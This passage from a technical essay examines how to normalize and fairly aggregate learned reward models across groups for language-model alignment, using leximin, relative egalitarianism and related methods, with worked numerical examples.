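| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Sum of shares | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

(The five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the ten cared about random subsets.)

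Leximin on raw returns does badly here because of the personal factors. The experiment is evidence for normalizing before applying leximin, but it doesn't test relative egalitarianism. By definition, relative egalitarianism would have given the worst-off person a normalized return at least as high as under max-quantile, but its Gini index and Nash welfare could have been better or worse than max-quantile's.

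Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the shares took up to two hours, and each rule then ran in less than ten minutes. Normalizing by range would not require this sampling. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms, so their method is still far from being usable for a language model, which can give an astronomical number of answers.

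### What learned rewards measure

Developers of language models usually obtain rewards through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of choosing answer y over answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

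A gap of 1.1 in reward corresponds to choosing the better answer 75 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.4 to choosing it 60 percent of the time. Comparisons can identify only what affects these gaps, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, and the amount can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility.

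The unit of reward isn't a measure of welfare either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities as encoding noise in the comparisons. If two groups care equally about an answer but one chooses less consistently, perhaps because its members were tired or disagreed, its reward gaps will be smaller. Leximin on raw rewards could then favour either group for reasons unrelated to how well the system serves it.

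Normalization removes part of this problem, because normalized rewards stay the same if inconsistency halves all of a group's reward gaps.

But a normalized reward is still not a normalized utility in Sprumont's sense, because it is estimated from choices between answers rather than between lotteries. Suppose a group chooses its best answer over a middling one 75 percent of the time, and the middling one over the worst 90 percent of the time. Under a logistic model, the reward gaps are about 1.1 and 2.2, which puts the middling answer two-thirds of the way from worst to best. Normally distributed noise would put it at about 0.66, so the choice of curve hardly matters in this case. But nobody has asked the group about gambles. Its members may well prefer the middling answer to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the best answer and a one-third chance of the worst, because how reliably people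 prefer one answer to another differs from how much risk they would take to get it. To apply Sprumont's theorem, a developer would have to ask about lotteries or assume that the two coincide.

### One nonsense answer can change the choice

Suppose a system has to choose one of three sensible answers, x, y and z, for two groups. The learned rewards, with group 1's first, are in the second column:

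| Answer | Reward | Normalized over x, y, z | Normalized with the nonsense answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (5, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) |
| y | (3, 4) | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.95, 0.8) |
| z | (1, 5) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1) |
| Nonsense | (−35, 0) | | (0, 0) |

With only the sensible answers, relative egalitarianism picks y, whose lowest normalized reward is 0.5. If a string of nonsense with rewards of (−35, 0) is added, the lowest normalized rewards become 0.2 for x, 0.8 for y and 0.9 for z. The rule now picks z, which is group 1's least preferred sensible answer. It also picks z if group 1's reward for the nonsense is any other number at or below −15. Randomizing doesn't keep the nonsense from affecting the result, since the best lottery changes from an 80 percent chance of y and a 20 percent chance of x to a 60 percent chance of z and a 40 percent chance of y.

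This effect of the menu is especially troublesome for language models, because they can produce any string of text and the worst string sets the zero. Reward models learn mainly from answers that people were willing to compare, so their scores for gibberish are extrapolations. The difference between −35 and 0 may reflect a quirk of the two reward models more than a difference between the groups. If both groups gave the nonsense −35, the rule would still pick y.

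The simplest remedy is to exclude bad answers before normalizing, but someone has to decide which answers are bad. Suppose a safety filter removes z as well as the nonsense. The remaining answers, x and y, have normalized utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rule selects a coin toss between them. Removing z, which the system wasn't going to give, halves group 2's chance of getting y. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers report what they exclude, who defines the limits, and whether the limits suppress some populations more than others. Under relative egalitarianism, such a report should include the answers that set each group's endpoints.

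Gonczarowski and Segev propose scaling over efficient answers only. This would also restore y, because everyone prefers every sensible answer to the nonsense. But a developer would still have to find the efficient answers among all the strings a model can produce.

Another option is to give rare answers less influence. *InfAlign* (2024) converts each reward into something like a percentile among the answers that a base model gives to the same prompt. It converts a single reward function, to prepare a model for procedures that select among several of its answers, but one could apply the same conversion before leximin. If the base model gives x, y and z equally often and nonsense once in a thousand attempts, allowing nonsense hardly changes the percentiles, and y ranks first either way.

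However, percentiles discard the strength of preferences and favour answers the base model already produces often. Suppose it produces z 90 percent of the time and x and y 5 percent each. Group 1 likes z least, but z is still at least as good for that group as 90 percent of the model's answers, because those answers are all z. For group 2, y is at least as good as only 10 percent of the answers. Leximin would pick z because the base model produces it so often.

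### Fairness on each prompt or across all of them

A language model answers many prompts, so a developer must also decide whether to apply the rule to each prompt separately or to the model's behaviour as a whole. Suppose two users disagree about how the model should answer two equally common prompts. On the first, getting their preferred answer is worth 10 to user 1 and 1 to user 2. On the second, the values are swapped.

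If the developer normalizes and applies leximin on each prompt, both users' rewards range from 0 to 1 on every prompt, and the model tosses a coin. Each user gets half of what they could have had. If the developer adds up the rewards across prompts first, each user's total ranges from 0 to 11. The best policy then follows user 1's preference on the first prompt and user 2's on the second, so each gets 10/11 of their maximum (about 0.91). Both users prefer this to the coin tosses, so a developer who respects the Pareto Principle for whole policies can't apply the rule prompt by prompt.

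The original version of *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a third method. It is one of the first theoretical treatments of learning from several parties' comparisons, and it opens with an example of why one reward function is not enough. Each half of a population has a favourite answer that the other half likes least, but both halves consider a third answer almost as good as their favourite. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the pooled comparisons make all three answers look equally good, although the third would satisfy nearly everyone.

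Zhong and colleagues learn a reward function for each party and consider several ways of combining them. They call one of these Leximin, although it uses only the minimum. For each prompt, it subtracts the reward of each party's worst answer from that party's reward and takes the lowest result, then averages over prompts. Like relative egalitarianism, this sets each party's worst option to zero, but it doesn't divide by the range.

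In the two-prompt example, if the model must always give the same answer to a given prompt, somebody gets 0 on each prompt and all policies tie. If it may randomize, and the minimum applies to expected rewards, the result is worse than tossing a coin on each prompt. On the first prompt, user 1 gets their way only 1/11 of the time, because that gives both users the same expected reward of 10/11. The roles are reversed on the second prompt, so each user mostly loses on the prompt they care about more and ends up with about 17 percent of their best possible total.

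Zhong and colleagues also found that using each party's worst answer as the zero makes learning harder. Their guarantee for the sum of utilities requires data that cover the best policy well. For the minimum utility, the data must also cover each party's worst answers, which developers have little other reason to collect. Dividing by the range would presumably require good data on each party's best answers too.

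A later version of the paper, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, averages over prompts before taking the minimum, which would find the 10/11 solution. Its formula for this objective no longer subtracts the reward of each party's worst answer. The paper's method was compared with a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible answers. Although the method optimized the product of the parties' rewards, it also came closer than the single model to the highest possible minimum.

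The same problem arises in other recent work. *APPA* (2026) trains language models for several groups and measures fairness on each question before averaging over questions. Such a measure would rate the policy that gives each user 10/11 as unfair on both questions, because one user gets everything on each. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a fairness measure to people's expected returns, whereas some earlier work averaged the fairness of individual runs. It points out that this objective cannot be split into a reward for each step, so training on step-by-step rewards will generally miss the best policy.

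The information that developers collect may not show a concern for overall fairness. In an example from *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), someone has to give a good to one of two recipients on each of two occasions. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one, so whether it is fair to give the first good to a particular recipient depends on who gets the second. Scoring each occasion separately cannot represent this concern. If the person also slightly favours a family member, a model that scores choices this way can account for them by the family preference alone.

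Even when we look at the whole policy, the trade between the two prompts is fair only if 10 and 1 measure what is at stake. Learned rewards may instead reflect how easy the answers are to tell apart. Almost everyone will reliably choose 4 over 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, so the gap between their rewards will be large even for a user who doesn't care. On an important medical question, people may choose inconsistently because the answers are hard to judge, and the gap will then be small. Normalizing over all prompts doesn't correct this, since it multiplies all of a user's rewards by the same factor.

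The result also depends on how common each prompt is. If the first prompt becomes ten times as common as the second, user 1's total ranges from 0 to 101 and user 2's from 0 to 20. The best policy then follows user 2's preference on the first prompt a third of the time, and both users get a normalized utility of about 0.66. A developer who tests the model on an unrepresentative set of prompts would calculate the wrong policy. And if different people ask each prompt, the user who loses on one gets no compensation on the other.

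### How other systems scale rewards before combining them

After 2024, several researchers combined a fairness rule with some form of scaling. Much of this work builds on MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model for the group with the lowest reward. *Projection Optimization* (2025) defines its objective as the lowest expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. Relative egalitarianism has no such penalty, and adding one makes the result depend on the unit of reward again. If a developer rescales rewards from a range of 0 to 40 to a range of 0 to 1 but leaves the penalty unchanged, the penalty becomes 40 times as strong relative to the rewards.

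*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. Its method learns features that groups' judgments have in common instead of treating each group separately, and it improved win rates by up to 20 percent. Relative egalitarianism would probably suffer from small samples too, since it must estimate both ends of every group's utility range. These estimates are especially unreliable because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high and the lowest too low.

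*MPO* (2025) normalizes rewards before taking the minimum, because otherwise a reward function that is always lower than the others would determine the minimum by itself. It adjusts each reward using the scores of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, a method from earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues. This removes arbitrary constants but doesn't divide by the range, so doubling one group's rewards still changes its normalized values.

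Other methods subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In the example with the nonsense answer, if all four answers count equally, the lowest value is about 0.58 for y and 0.45 for z, so choosing the answer with the higher minimum still selects y. The result depends on which answers the developer includes and how often, but a single extreme answer has less influence than it does under range normalization.

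*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses this method to normalize different measures of the quality of medical answers before adding them up. It calculates the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of answers, because recalculating them as the model changes makes training unstable. The same precaution would suit relative egalitarianism, because if the endpoints of each person's range came from the model's current answers, every round of training could change who counts as worst off.

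The choice of scale affects the result even among methods that add rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks stakeholders how much weight different considerations should have, scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and averages them. If one person cares only about the first of two considerations and another gives them weights in the ratio 3 to 4, the average gives the first consideration twice the weight of the second. If each person's weights had to add up to 1 instead, which the paper mentions as an alternative, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1.

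Two systems use the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula, which divides by a range. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) trains a prediction model to maximize the smallest relative improvement over a baseline in any group. It notes that with more than two groups, the formula can leave gains unused, which leximin would prevent. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the formula to decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as the parties. It chooses an action for each case separately, so a party can't accept a loss on one loan in exchange for a gain on another that matters more to that party.

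| Method | Scale | How it combines the values | Main difference from relative egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in Alamdari and colleagues | Raw returns | Leximin | No normalization |
| Max-quantile | Share of policies | Lowest value | Uses shares, not ranges |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2024 version | Worst answer at 0, no fixed maximum | Lowest value on each prompt | Doesn't divide by the range |
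| *MPO* | Relative to a reference model | Lowest value | Doesn't divide by the range |
| *Quark Medical Alignment* | Mean and standard deviation | Sum | Not egalitarian |
| *Maximin Relative Improvement* | Baseline at 0, best result at 1 | Lowest value | Uses a baseline as the zero |

A developer who finds leximin too extreme could maximize the sum of normalized rewards while guaranteeing each person a minimum, or floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a floor on each person's welfare can be a linear constraint when maximizing a weighted sum. If the options are x, y and z, without the nonsense answer, y has the highest sum of normalized rewards, at 1.25, and still wins with a floor of 0.5. With a floor of 0.6, the only solution is the leximin lottery, which gives y an 80 percent chance and x a 20 percent chance, and the sum falls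 to 1.2. The developer can see how much raising the floor lowers the sum, but the floor means little if a nonsense answer sets the zero.
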